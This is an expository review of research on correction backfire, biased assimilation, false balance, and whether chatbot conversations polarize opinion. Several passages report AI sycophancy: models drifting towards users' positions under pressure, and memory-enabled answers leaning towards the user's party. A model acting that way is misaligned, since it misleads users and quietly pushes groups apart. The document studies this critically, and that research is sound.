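In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016), Wood and Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They corrected claims on 52 issues, chosen because backfire seemed likely, and no correction backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections worked on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

Poynter (2016) reported that an early version of the study, with 8,100 people and 36 topics, found one case of backfire. It was again about Iraqi weapons, and it disappeared when Wood and Porter phrased the correction more simply. One case in 36 isn't much evidence anyway, because even if none of the corrections had any effect, 36 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one significant result in the wrong direction.

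Wood and Porter tested corrections of factual claims. Guess and Coppock also measured opinions about policy, which matters more for a question like rent control. They ran three experiments:

- After a mass shooting in Orlando in 2016, 2,122 Americans saw graphs suggesting that gun control reduces deaths and injuries, graphs suggesting the opposite, or nothing. Among people who had previously favoured stricter gun laws, support was 93% with no graphs and 85% after the graphs against gun control.
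- Another 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Opponents of a high minimum wage who saw two videos in favour of raising it named a wage about $0.60 higher than opponents who saw one video from each side. Supporters who saw two videos against a rise named one about $1.70 lower.
- In the third experiment, 686 people read two invented studies on whether the death penalty deters crime. On a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence, reading two studies in favour rather than two against made a difference of about one point, among supporters and opponents alike.

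(The numbers of people in the last two experiments come from the paper's later *Errata*, which left its conclusions unchanged.)

Guess and Coppock estimated 24 effects for people with different starting views. Of these, 23 went in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of the 24 were statistically significant. The one effect in the opposite direction was tiny (0.04 on a composite scale of gun policy views, with a standard error of 0.06).

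Guess and Coppock say that their averages can't rule out backfire in a minority of readers. If 90% of readers move 1 point towards the evidence and 10% move 1 point away, the average still moves 0.8 points towards it. Backfire in a minority should increase the spread of opinion, but this is hard to detect. In the same example, if the standard deviation is 2 without the evidence, it rises only to about 2.09 with it, and groups of 200 people are far too small to show such a difference reliably.

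Support did vary more in one of the minimum wage groups that saw both sides. Its standard deviation was 2.09 on a seven-point scale among people who watched an older presenter argue for a rise and another argue against it, compared with 1.64 among people who watched videos that took no side. Some backfire could explain this, but so could everyone moving the right way, with some people moving much further than others.

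### How noise can look like backfire

Measurement error could also explain apparent backfire. According to *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, Swire-Thompson and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that most studies reporting backfire had measured belief with a single question. Participants might also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly.

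A noisy question is especially misleading when researchers ask it twice without a control group. Imagine 900 people whose underlying belief in a false claim is 5 out of 10. Their ratings are noisy, so each time they answer, a third say 4, a third say 5 and a third say 6, regardless of what they said before. They then read a correction that lowers everyone's next rating by half a point.

| First rating | Average second rating, no correction | Average second rating, after correction | Apparent change | True effect |
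|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 4.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The 300 people who first said 4 appear to believe the claim more after the correction only because their first ratings were low by chance and their second ratings moved back towards their usual level, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. Counting the people whose ratings rose is also misleading. A third of the 900 give a higher rating the second time, so a careless researcher could report that the correction backfired on 300 people. But a control group that read about something else would also have 300 people whose ratings rose. Comparing the two groups' averages would show the correction's true effect.

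Regression to the mean has the opposite effect on people who start high. For those who first said 6, it makes the correction look three times as effective as it is. Without a control group, a study is therefore likely to miss backfire among strong believers and to show it among doubters when none occurred.

Researchers had two groups, first of 388 people and then of 532, rate a set of misconceptions more than once. The misconceptions whose corrections seemed to backfire most were the ones people rated least consistently. Averaging the answers to several questions reduces the noise in the ratings. If the questions have independent errors of the same size, the average of four has half the noise of one.

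*Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated an earlier experiment in which a list of vaccine myths and facts had seemed to backfire, but did not reproduce the effect. One theory was that repeating a myth makes it more familiar and so more believable, which would be a problem for any AI answer that states a false view before rebutting it. The new experiment used several questions per outcome and measured beliefs before the correction as well as after. It also included a list of myths that were labelled as myths but not accompanied by facts, a format that should be particularly prone to backfire on this theory.

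Regression to the mean can't explain Nyhan and Reifler's results, because they compared randomly assigned groups and asked each student only once. But a single noisy question in a group of 33 people can easily produce a large difference by chance.

### Why false beliefs survive corrections

Nyhan has largely abandoned the idea that backfire is common. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he calls it "extremely rare in practice" and complains that journalists and researchers read far too much into the 2010 paper. After that paper, he and Reifler worked with Wood and Porter on an experiment in which correcting a claim by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs more accurate, whichever candidate they supported.

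But false beliefs do last. In 2015, 42% of Americans still thought that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan attributes this to corrections whose effects fade or that never reach people, and to politicians who keep repeating the claim. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans believed that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

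The meta-analyses support this picture. *Debunking* found that corrections had large effects, but that false beliefs also persisted substantially. This persistence is different from backfire. If a false story raises someone's belief from 2 to 8 and a correction lowers it to 5, the story still has an influence, but the correction has helped. *Debunking* also found that more detailed corrections were associated with larger corrective effects and, oddly, with more persistence, so adding detail to a rebuttal isn't guaranteed to help. Nyhan warns that publication bias may have inflated the averages, and that corrections have less effect on real political topics than on others.

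People can also accept a fact without changing their opinion. A supporter of rent control might accept that some landlords sold their flats after a cap but blame the landlords rather than the cap. Guess and Coppock describe a more troubling example, a 2014 experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which correcting a misperception about vaccines made people already averse to them *less* willing to vaccinate. Nyhan and Reifler found the same thing in 2015. The backfire was in what people said they would do, which can occur even if they accept the correction.

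### A month of opposing tweets

The strongest evidence against the sceptics is a Twitter experiment that Bail and colleagues published in 2018. They paid Republicans and Democrats to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal account ended up with more conservative views than Republicans in the control group. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the change was not statistically significant.

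Bail and colleagues' design is hard to dismiss because it had a control group, the experiment ran in people's ordinary feeds, and exposure lasted weeks rather than minutes. By Guess and Coppock's reasoning, if a randomised group moves the wrong way on average, the treatment must have backfired for at least some of its members, unless the result is due to chance.

The experiment doesn't show that evidence backfires, though. Participants saw a stream of messages from political opponents. Some probably contained evidence, and many probably attacked the participants' own side. The researchers measured general political position rather than belief in any particular claim, so we can't tell whether people reacted to the arguments, the tone or the names attached to the messages.

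*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with a two-month Facebook experiment in which people saw news from outlets on the opposing side, and affective polarization (dislike of people on the other political side) fell. The two results aren't strictly contradictory, since views can become more extreme while dislike decreases. The Facebook study also used news outlets instead of individual opinion leaders. If that explains the difference, an AI answer that sets out the other side's reasons in a neutral tone should carry less risk than a feed of posts from that side's politicians.

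### Chatbots that disagree with people

In the first prominent test with AI, Costello and colleagues (2024) had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4, which argued against it using specific evidence. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. Much larger studies of political opinion followed, including one by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), and on average people again moved towards the chatbot's position.

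In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel tested conditions closer to those in which backfire should appear. They asked 1,035 US adults for their views on aid to Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. A chatbot built on GPT-4o-mini then argued against each person's most extreme view. Some versions of the chatbot argued bluntly. Others acknowledged the person's points, and some of these also asked questions. A control group chatted with the AI about firefighters.

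The researchers measured *issue polarization*, the distance between a person's rating and the middle of an 11-point scale, which ranges from 0 to 5. It fell more among people whose chatbot disagreed with them than in the control group. The difference was about 0.3 points on the scale for both the chatbot that acknowledged people's points and asked questions ($d$ = 0.27) and the blunt one ($d$ = 0.28). These figures combine two experiments, and the groups did not differ significantly in the first one alone.

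Issue polarization fell by about 0.6 points on average across all participants, so the control group, who only talked about firefighters, must have become less extreme too, by perhaps 0.3 or 0.4 points. That drop is probably regression to the mean, since Hruschka and Appel had picked each person's most extreme rating as the topic. Without a control group, the benefit would have looked roughly twice as large.

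This is good evidence that backfire wasn't the typical response, but weaker evidence about people with the most extreme views. The average starting score was about 4.1 out of 5, so many participants must have begun at the end of the scale. Their scores could stay the same or become more moderate, but not more extreme.

People who talked to the blunt chatbot felt colder towards humans who disagreed with them than people who talked to the more attentive chatbot did ($d$ = 0.55), and apparently colder than the control group. A developer who saw only this result might call it a backfire effect, though the same people's opinions had become more moderate.

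In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss US defence spending with a chatbot that argued for a cut, argued for an increase or stayed neutral. The chatbots that took a side used accurate information but appealed to values such as avoiding waste. Participants rated their preferred level of spending from 1 to 8 before and after the conversation. The researchers conclude that people with more extreme views may become entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them. They report backfire in 12 of the 35 conservatives who spoke to the chatbot arguing for a cut and 32 of the 62 liberals who spoke to the one arguing for an increase.

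They describe the study as exploratory, and the counts don't support much more than that. The 32 liberals argued with the chatbot but did not change their rating, so by the strict definition they failed to update. To find out whether disagreement caused anyone to move away, we can compare the arguing chatbots with the neutral one:

| | With the opposing chatbot | With the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
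| Conservatives who wanted more spending afterwards | 12 of 35 (34%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| Conservatives who wanted less | 8 of 35 (23%) | 6 of 35 (17%) |
| Liberals who wanted less spending afterwards | 7 of 62 (11%) | 9 of 68 (13%) |
| Liberals who wanted more | 23 of 62 (37%) | 9 of 68 (13%) |

Conservatives moved away from the opposing chatbot's position slightly more often than they moved in the same direction with the neutral chatbot, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference was about −13 to 30 percentage points. Liberals moved away slightly less often, and nearly three times as many moved towards the chatbot's position. However, many liberals started near the bottom of the scale and had little room to move lower.

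The study could have missed some backfire among people who left. Of the 514 people recruited, 178 dropped out or didn't complete the required six exchanges, and the people most annoyed by the chatbot may have been the most likely to quit.

Wise and colleagues also compared what people wrote before and after the conversation, and counted some people as entrenched because their reasons had become firmer. This might be a real change that ratings don't capture. But people usually explain a view more firmly after defending it for several minutes, so the researchers would need coders to judge the texts without knowing which chatbot each person had talked to.

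### The risk in an unwelcome paragraph

When an AI answer gives evidence against a false belief, the risk that it will backfire on average is small. Wood and Porter detected no average backfire on any of 52 issues, even though they had looked for issues where it was likely. As a rule of thumb, if something happens in none of $n$ cases, its true rate is probably below $3/n$, which here is about 6% of issues. This limit applies only to averages, and a backfire too weak for the experiments to detect could be more common. Fear of backfire is still a poor reason to leave the evidence out of a weighted answer or an answer with a rebuttal.

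We know less about answers without a verdict, because they also contain arguments for the user's own side. If a supporter of rent control reads both cases and becomes more supportive, the paragraph against rent control may have backfired, or the paragraph in favour may have persuaded them. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving some supporters both paragraphs and others only the favourable one. If the unwelcome paragraph backfires, supporters who read both should end up more in favour of rent control than those who read only the favourable one. The researchers would need about 390 supporters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ = 0.2.

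Staged debates probably carry the most risk of backfire, at least when the personas have party labels and attack each other, because such debates most resemble the Twitter feed in Bail and colleagues' study. In a small experiment, Shi and colleagues found no sign that a debate between personas changed people's views less than a two-column list did, but they did not design the experiment to detect backfire. A better test would keep the arguments the same and vary only the party labels and the hostility.

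## Polarization after reading the same answer

Two people can read the same AI answer and end up further apart, even if none of its evidence backfires. A supporter of rent control may accept the paragraph in favour and dismiss the one against, while an opponent does the reverse. Psychologists reported this pattern in 1979, and their experiment is still the most widely cited of its kind. But they relied on people's own reports of how much their opinions had changed, and researchers who measured opinions before and after have rarely found the same pattern.

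### Opinions, feelings and judgements of evidence

*Opinion polarization* is a wider spread of opinions on an issue, or a wider gap between groups. It differs from *affective polarization*, the dislike of people on the other political side. Researchers often measure this dislike by asking how warmly someone feels towards each party and subtracting one rating from the other. A Democrat who gives Democrats 80 out of 100 and Republicans 30 has a score of 50. The score falls to 40 if they rate Republicans 10 points higher or Democrats 10 points lower.

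In *biased assimilation*, people judge evidence more favourably when it fits their views. An opponent of rent control might rate a study 8 out of 10 for quality if it finds that rent control leads landlords to sell their flats, but rate an equally careful study 4 out of 10 if it finds that rent control makes tenants more secure. This is biased assimilation even if the person's support for a rent cap doesn't change.

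Each of these can occur without the others. Hruschka and Appel's blunt chatbot made people's opinions more moderate but left them colder towards those who disagreed. Biased assimilation can also occur without pushing opinions apart. Supporters of a cap who read only evidence against it, and discount that evidence by half, still move slightly towards the other side.

### The death penalty experiment

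*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) studied 48 Stanford students with strong views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so a difference in quality between the methods couldn't explain any disagreement between the groups.

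For each study, the students first saw a card with the result, and then a longer description with critics' objections and replies to them. They rated the quality of the studies and the change in their own views, both on scales from −8 to 8:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
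| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters murder | +1.4 | −1.8 |

Each group had a higher opinion of the study that agreed with it, a pattern called biased assimilation. Both groups also said the same mixed evidence had made them more sure of their original view.

The split was much clearer after students had read the details. After seeing only the card with a study's result, both groups reported moving toward that result. The card showing deterrence moved supporters by 1.3 points and opponents by 0.4, and the other card moved them by −0.7 and −0.9. The methods and criticisms seem to have given students what they needed to dismiss the study they disliked. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, try harder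 to refute them, and then judge them weaker.

The last two rows of the table are the weak point because Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed instead of comparing their views before and after. Someone who already supports the death penalty as strongly as the scale allows can still report having moved 2 points further. A student who has just written an essay about the flaws in one study may also feel more convinced without holding a different opinion. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found substantial biased assimilation, along with polarization in the changes that people *reported* on capital punishment. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after has found polarization.

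Guess and Coppock also repeated the original procedure exactly with 118 people online. Supporters of the death penalty reported moving 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against, both more than in 1979. The result replicates very well, but it doesn't show that mixed evidence polarizes readers, as people usually think. All the students in 1979 read the same evidence, so there was no group to compare them with. In Guess and Coppock's full experiment, which compared randomly assigned groups, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence.

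But *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) lists several later experiments in which people's beliefs moved apart. In two of them, one on eight political issues and one on the assassination of John F. Kennedy, people with strong prior beliefs diverged and people with weak ones didn't. In another, people read one study on each side of whether coffee causes a disease. Those who didn't drink coffee became surer that it does, while heavy coffee drinkers didn't change their minds, so the gap between the two groups grew.

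Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguish two changes that both look like polarization. Someone may move from a moderate position to an extreme one, or from no position to a moderate one. They found that mixed evidence does move some people from moderate to extreme positions, but infrequently. Helping people with no position form a moderate one is arguably the purpose of a multi-perspective answer. If many readers have never thought about rent control, a good answer should make their views diverge as they work out what they think.

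Biased assimilation is a solid finding, so chatbot developers can expect users to prefer the paragraph that agrees with them. It is much less certain that users' opinions will move apart as a result.

### How mixed evidence can split readers

Readers can become more confident after reading mixed evidence without making a logical error, if they trust one study more than the other. Suppose an AI answer describes two studies of whether rent caps reduce evictions. The favourable study finds that they do, and the unfavourable one finds that they don't. A reliable study gets the right result 80% of the time. An unreliable study is equally likely to find either result whatever the truth is, so it provides no evidence.

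If a reader thinks a study has a probability $r$ of being reliable, its result should multiply the odds of its own conclusion by

$$\frac{0.8r + 0.5(1-r)}{0.2r + 0.5(1-r)}$$

Reader A starts out 60% sure that caps reduce evictions, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A thinks the favourable study is 90% likely to be reliable and the unfavourable one 20% likely. The favourable study multiplies A's odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.35. The unfavourable study divides them by 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27. A ends up with odds of

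$$1.5 \times \frac{3.35}{1.27} \approx 3.95$$

which is a probability of about 80%. Reader B starts at 40% and trusts the studies the other way round, so the same calculation takes B to about 20%. The gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 60.

| Who trusts which study | Reader A (starts at 60%) | Reader B (starts at 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each trusts the study on their own side more (90% and 20%) | 80% | 20% |
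| Each trusts both studies equally | 60% | 40% |
| Both trust the favourable study more (90% and 20%) | 80% | 64% |

If each reader trusts both studies equally, the studies cancel out and neither reader's belief changes. If both readers think the favourable study is better, their beliefs shift in the same direction and the gap shrinks slightly, to 16 points. The readers' starting beliefs are the same in every row, so the split comes entirely from their disagreement about which study to trust.

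This suggests that the format of the answer affects the outcome. An answer without a verdict leaves readers to decide which study is reliable, which makes the outcome in the first row possible. A weighted answer that explains why one study is better could produce the outcome in the third row, but only if readers on both sides believe the explanation. For a reader who thinks the chatbot is biased, the outcome may remain that of the first row whatever the chatbot writes about the studies.

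### When it is rational to move apart

Jern and colleagues studied when two perfectly logical people could change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. They assumed that the two people agree on how the parts of the problem are related and differ only in their starting beliefs. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, both people's beliefs must move in the same direction. If it also depends on something else they disagree about, such as the reliability of a study, their beliefs can move apart.

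In the paper's account of the death penalty experiment, the "something else" is instead whether the experts are right. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and also 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. She assumes that studies usually find the truth when the experts are right, but could go either way when the experts are wrong. One study on each side is therefore more likely if the experts are wrong, so reading both makes her surer that they are. With the paper's numbers, her belief in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%. Bob, who has the opposite beliefs, falls from 20% to about 12%.

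Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 experiment can't rule out that the students reasoned like this. Divergence doesn't depend on carefully picked numbers, since it occurred in between 5% and 12% of cases in computer simulations with randomly chosen probabilities. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, also argue that unbiased readers can polarize.

Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason this way by giving 417 people a medical puzzle with two contradictory test results. For some people, one result pointed to a common disease and the other to a rare one, so the logical response was to discount the second result and become surer of the original diagnosis. Among those who also had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became surer, compared with 22% in a control group whose results didn't name particular diseases, so people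 did respond to the logic of the situation. But many still got it wrong. Without that extra question, the most common response in the first group was to become less sure (40%).

Alice's reasoning works less well for an AI answer. If a chatbot always presents one study from each side, the mix reflects the chatbot's format, not the state of the research. Alice then learns nothing about the experts from the disagreement between the two studies, so she should stay at 80%.

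A reader can also go wrong by counting the same belief twice. Readers can reasonably be more suspicious of a study whose result seems unlikely, and Lord and colleagues accepted this, giving reports of herbal cures for cancer as an example. Suppose a reader is 60% sure that caps reduce evictions, and before seeing the results thinks each study is 50% likely to be reliable. After seeing both results, the reader should rate the favourable study about 48% likely to be reliable and the unfavourable one about 42%. The reader's belief about evictions should stay at 60%, because it has already gone into those two ratings. Using the ratings to weigh the studies again would raise the belief to 62%. A reader who started at 40% and made the same mistake would end at 38%.

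In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst raises a more general objection to accounts like these. In standard probability theory, a person's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later. If A knows that reading a chatbot's answer will leave them 80% confident in a claim, they should be 80% confident already. The worked example obeys this rule only because the study A trusted could have come out the other way, which would have made A less sure. Dorst argues that real polarization is often predictable, because people know their opinions on guns and abortion will probably end up matching those of one party or the other. He thinks predictable polarization can still be rational, but only for people who are unsure what the rational opinion is.

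A practical test of A's reasoning is whether A would have trusted the favourable study as much if it had found the opposite. The students in Lord and colleagues' experiment mostly fail this test, since they preferred the study that agreed with them whichever method it used. A user who distrusts a study because it covered only 40 flats would pass.

### Chatbots compared with deliberative polls

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, measured what ordinary chatbot conversations do to the spread of opinion. Their standard of comparison is the *deliberative poll*, which James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss policy proposals in small groups, put questions to competing experts, and answer the survey again. Organisers have run more than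 150 of these polls in 50 countries, according to Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*

The idea behind the benchmark is that people can agree on a fair way of changing minds even if they disagree about which opinions are right. If chatbots move people in the same directions as deliberative polls, that is some reassurance about the chatbots' influence.

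The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls with 2,460 participants in total. Some were about US policy, such as a wealth tax or ranked-choice voting, and others were about how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans. Three-quarters discussed one group of proposals with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The rest were a control group and chatted with a model about travel. Conversations about the proposals lasted 10 minutes on average, and everyone rated their agreement with the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after their conversation.

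On average, opinions shifted in much the same directions as in the polls. This association was significant for both the US policy questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01) but didn't appear in the control group. The six models had very similar effects, although users liked some of them much more than others.

The spread of opinion was different:

| | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
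|---|---|---|
| Change in standard deviation, US policy questions | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Change in standard deviation, chatbot questions | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Change in the gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

Unlike the polls, the chatbots didn't bring people closer together, but it is less certain that they pushed people apart. Hewitt and colleagues found that the standard deviation of opinions rose significantly after the conversations (p < 0.01), but the difference from the control group fell short of significance (p = 0.07). The comparison with the control group is the one that matters, because people might give more varied answers the second time for other reasons. The control group had only about 85 people per topic, so this comparison was not very sensitive.

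The rise was also small. If the standard deviation was about 3 to begin with, an increase of 0.11 is less than 4%. That could happen if everyone moved about 0.13 points away from the average, which would mean that two camps were separating. It could also happen if everyone moved 0.8 points up or down at random, whatever they had believed before:

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 3.10$$

In that case the conversations would have moved people's views in different directions without making either side more extreme, perhaps because users asked about different things. The gap between Democrats and Republicans didn't change, which fits this second explanation a little better but isn't conclusive.

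None of this directly tests multi-perspective answers, because the researchers didn't ask the models to be balanced. The models' only standing instruction was not to reveal their name or company, according to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*. Users could send or edit a ready-made opening message, which asked the chatbot to be a "discussion partner" and to help them explore their own views. A chatbot might reasonably respond by helping users develop the reasons they already had. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, may explain why opinions didn't converge, but they didn't test this.

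The polls also differ from the chatbots in several ways. Poll participants read balanced materials, heard from experts who disagreed and met people with other views. Any of these could have narrowed the spread of opinion, but a multi-perspective answer can easily copy only the first.

### Chatbots that took a side

Two other experiments from 2026 did reduce polarization. In both, the chatbot had an assigned position to defend.

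In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue about issues such as postal voting and oil drilling. Some argued for their own view and others argued against it. Most (469) argued with a chatbot that opposed whichever side they were arguing, and the other 58 wrote an essay on their own.

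Among people who defended their own view while the chatbot presented the opposing case, affective polarization fell by 0.34 standard deviations after an adversarial debate and by 0.27 after a more collaborative discussion. Devil's advocates, who argued against their own view, showed a smaller drop (a difference of $d$ = 0.21) and moved less towards the other side's opinion ($d$ = 0.20). Zhu and colleagues had expected the opposite, because studies of classroom debates favour playing devil's advocate. One likely reason is that the devil's advocates had to find the opposing arguments themselves, while the chatbot gave them arguments for what they already believed.

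The chatbots look less impressive when compared with essay writing. People who defended their own view against a chatbot moved further towards the other side than people who defended theirs in an essay ($d$ = 0.43), but their advantage in affective polarization was not quite significant ($d$ = 0.33, p = 0.058). They also ended up less supportive of democratic norms than the essay writers ($d$ = 0.35). When Zhu and colleagues pooled the chatbot groups and compared them with the essay groups, the chatbots had no clear advantage in affective polarization.

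In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Kim, Seckin and colleagues had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each choose an issue that mattered to them and discuss it with GPT-4.1. They randomly assigned the chatbot a party, either the user's or the other one, and an opinion that agreed or disagreed with the user's. They predicted that polarization would fall most when the chatbot's opinion was not the one usually expected from its party.

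Affective polarization averaged 47.5 before the conversation. A chatbot from the other party that *agreed* with the user lowered it by 5.3 points compared with an agreeing chatbot from the user's own party, mainly because people felt warmer towards the other party. A chatbot from the user's own party that *disagreed* lowered it by 3.1 points, mainly because people felt colder towards their own side. Both chatbots also made people think the two parties were closer together on the issue.

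Kim and colleagues used the chatbot that agreed with the user and belonged to the user's party as the baseline, so some of the difference could come from this chatbot raising polarization rather than the others lowering it. Nearly all the effects had disappeared a month later. People's own opinions on the issue didn't become more moderate or more extreme in any group.

These results are compatible with the rise in spread that Hewitt and colleagues found, partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Kim and colleagues changed how people felt about the parties and how far apart they thought the parties were, but not their opinions on the issue. Zhu and colleagues measured opinions on the issue, but they counted any movement towards the other side as a reduction in polarization, even if it didn't narrow the spread. For example, a lukewarm supporter who became a firm opponent would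 count as a reduction.

The chatbots also behaved differently. In Zhu and colleagues' successful condition, users had to deal with opposing arguments because the chatbot kept making them, as did the chatbots in Hruschka and Appel's study that argued against people's most extreme views. The models in the comparison with deliberative polls could simply go along with the user. This would favour answers that state the opposing case properly, whether in a paragraph or through a persona in a staged debate. It remains an inference, because the successful chatbots gave one side of the argument and not both. (A developer could also narrow the spread by telling a chatbot to steer everyone to the midpoint of the scale, but that has little to do with informing them.)

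In the most direct experiment, researchers would give one large group the same multi-perspective answer and another an irrelevant text, then compare how much the spread of opinion changes in each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in spread from 3 to 3.11 on a single question, they would need roughly 2,300 people per group, even if ratings before and after reading correlated at 0.9. With a few hundred people, they could only detect a much larger effect.

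### Answers that drift towards the user

So far, both readers have had the same answer. In practice, a supporter and an opponent of rent control may get different answers to the same question, because many chatbots remember earlier conversations.

The Algorithms+Elections Project's audit of ChatGPT, run just before the November 2026 midterms, also found that with memory on, election answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. If the shift was the same for both parties, answers to a Democrat and a Republican would differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a little under 0.2 points on the judges' seven-point scale of slant.

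That difference is very small, and the figures are preliminary, but the slant would be hard for a user to notice. ChatGPT recommended outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources. The answers differed in emphasis, so answers with a section for each side can still give a Democrat and a Republican slightly different impressions of which side has the better case.

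An answer can also change during a conversation. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people consider controversial questions, such as whether parents should track their children with GPS. One group read a fixed statement against their view. The others argued for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which started on the opposite side from them. For some of these people, the model also had a profile with their age, occupation and opinions. The researchers measured the positions of both the people and the model on a five-point scale:

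| | Average change in people's opinions | Average change in the model's position |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with the user's profile | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People's opinions changed barely more after arguing with the chatbot than after reading the statement, and neither difference was significant. These averages ignore direction, so they include the ordinary noise in people's ratings. The model's position moved much more, and the gap between it and the user's shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.7. The model usually ended near neutral rather than on the user's side. Personal stories and emotional appeals moved it about as effectively as logical arguments did.

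Jiang and colleagues conclude that giving the model the user's profile made it concede more. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between 1.19 and 1.48, with just over 80 people in each group, has a p-value of about 0.10. The evidence is stronger that people underestimated how far the model had moved. They also rated the two versions as about equally sycophantic, at 4.6 and 4.4 on a 1-to-9 scale.

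If a chatbot that starts out opposed to the user drifts to neutral, one that starts out balanced might drift to the user's side. A user who objects to each point against rent control could end the conversation with a chatbot that mostly supports rent control. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this, and GPT-4o was unusually agreeable by the standards of late 2026. But the risk applies to any model that gives way to pressure rather than to good arguments.

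It is less clear whether a chatbot's agreement makes people more extreme. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, half the chatbots agreed with the user, and people who talked to them didn't become more extreme than people whose chatbot disagreed. This counts against the simplest version of the sycophancy explanation. However, the conversations had at most four exchanges, and people had chosen issues that mattered to them, so many may already have held firm opinions. We can learn even less from Song and colleagues' study of a chatbot that always agreed with students, because it sorted opinions into three categories and would have missed a student who went from mildly to strongly in favour.

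Researchers could test whether sycophancy caused the wider spread of opinion that Hewitt and colleagues observed by randomly assigning users to versions of the same model that are told to agree with them, told to give both sides, or given no instructions. If sycophancy was the cause, opinions should spread furthest among users of the agreeing version, and the version without instructions should resemble that version more than the balanced one.

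Even a small lean could matter if it always favours the user's side. The lopsided answer with six claims for a rent cap and two against might shift readers by about 0.1 to 0.4 points out of 10. If everyone reads that answer, supporters and opponents move in the same direction and the gap between them stays about the same. But if each user gets a version that favours their own side, the same lean pushes the two groups apart by 0.2 to 0.8 points. A developer who tests only the first answer in each conversation, and only from new accounts, would miss this effect.

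## False balance on questions with a known answer

A chatbot that presents views as equally credible when the evidence for them is unequal can mislead all its users in the same direction, even if it gives everyone the same answer.

*False balance* occurs when the weight an answer gives to competing views doesn't match the evidence for them. Anything that tells readers how seriously to take a view gives it weight, such as the space it gets or the experts quoted in its favour. An answer can be falsely balanced even if every sentence in it is true. For example, "Some scientists blame greenhouse gases, while others point to natural cycles" is accurate, because a few scientists do point to natural cycles, but it wrongly suggests that scientists are seriously divided.

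Giving equal space to tenants' and landlords' interests isn't false balance, because no evidence can rank those interests. Reporting that a false view exists isn't false balance either. "Many parents worry that vaccines cause autism, but large studies have found no link" mentions the false view and makes clear that the evidence is against it. An answer that rebuts a false view may even spend more words on it than on the true one. An answer can also make the opposite error, by presenting one side as right in a dispute that experts haven't settled.

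### One expert from each side

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four kinds of news article. One presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one presented only the claims against, one presented only the claims for, and one covered an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. In a similar experiment with 320 students, those who read a balanced article were also less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

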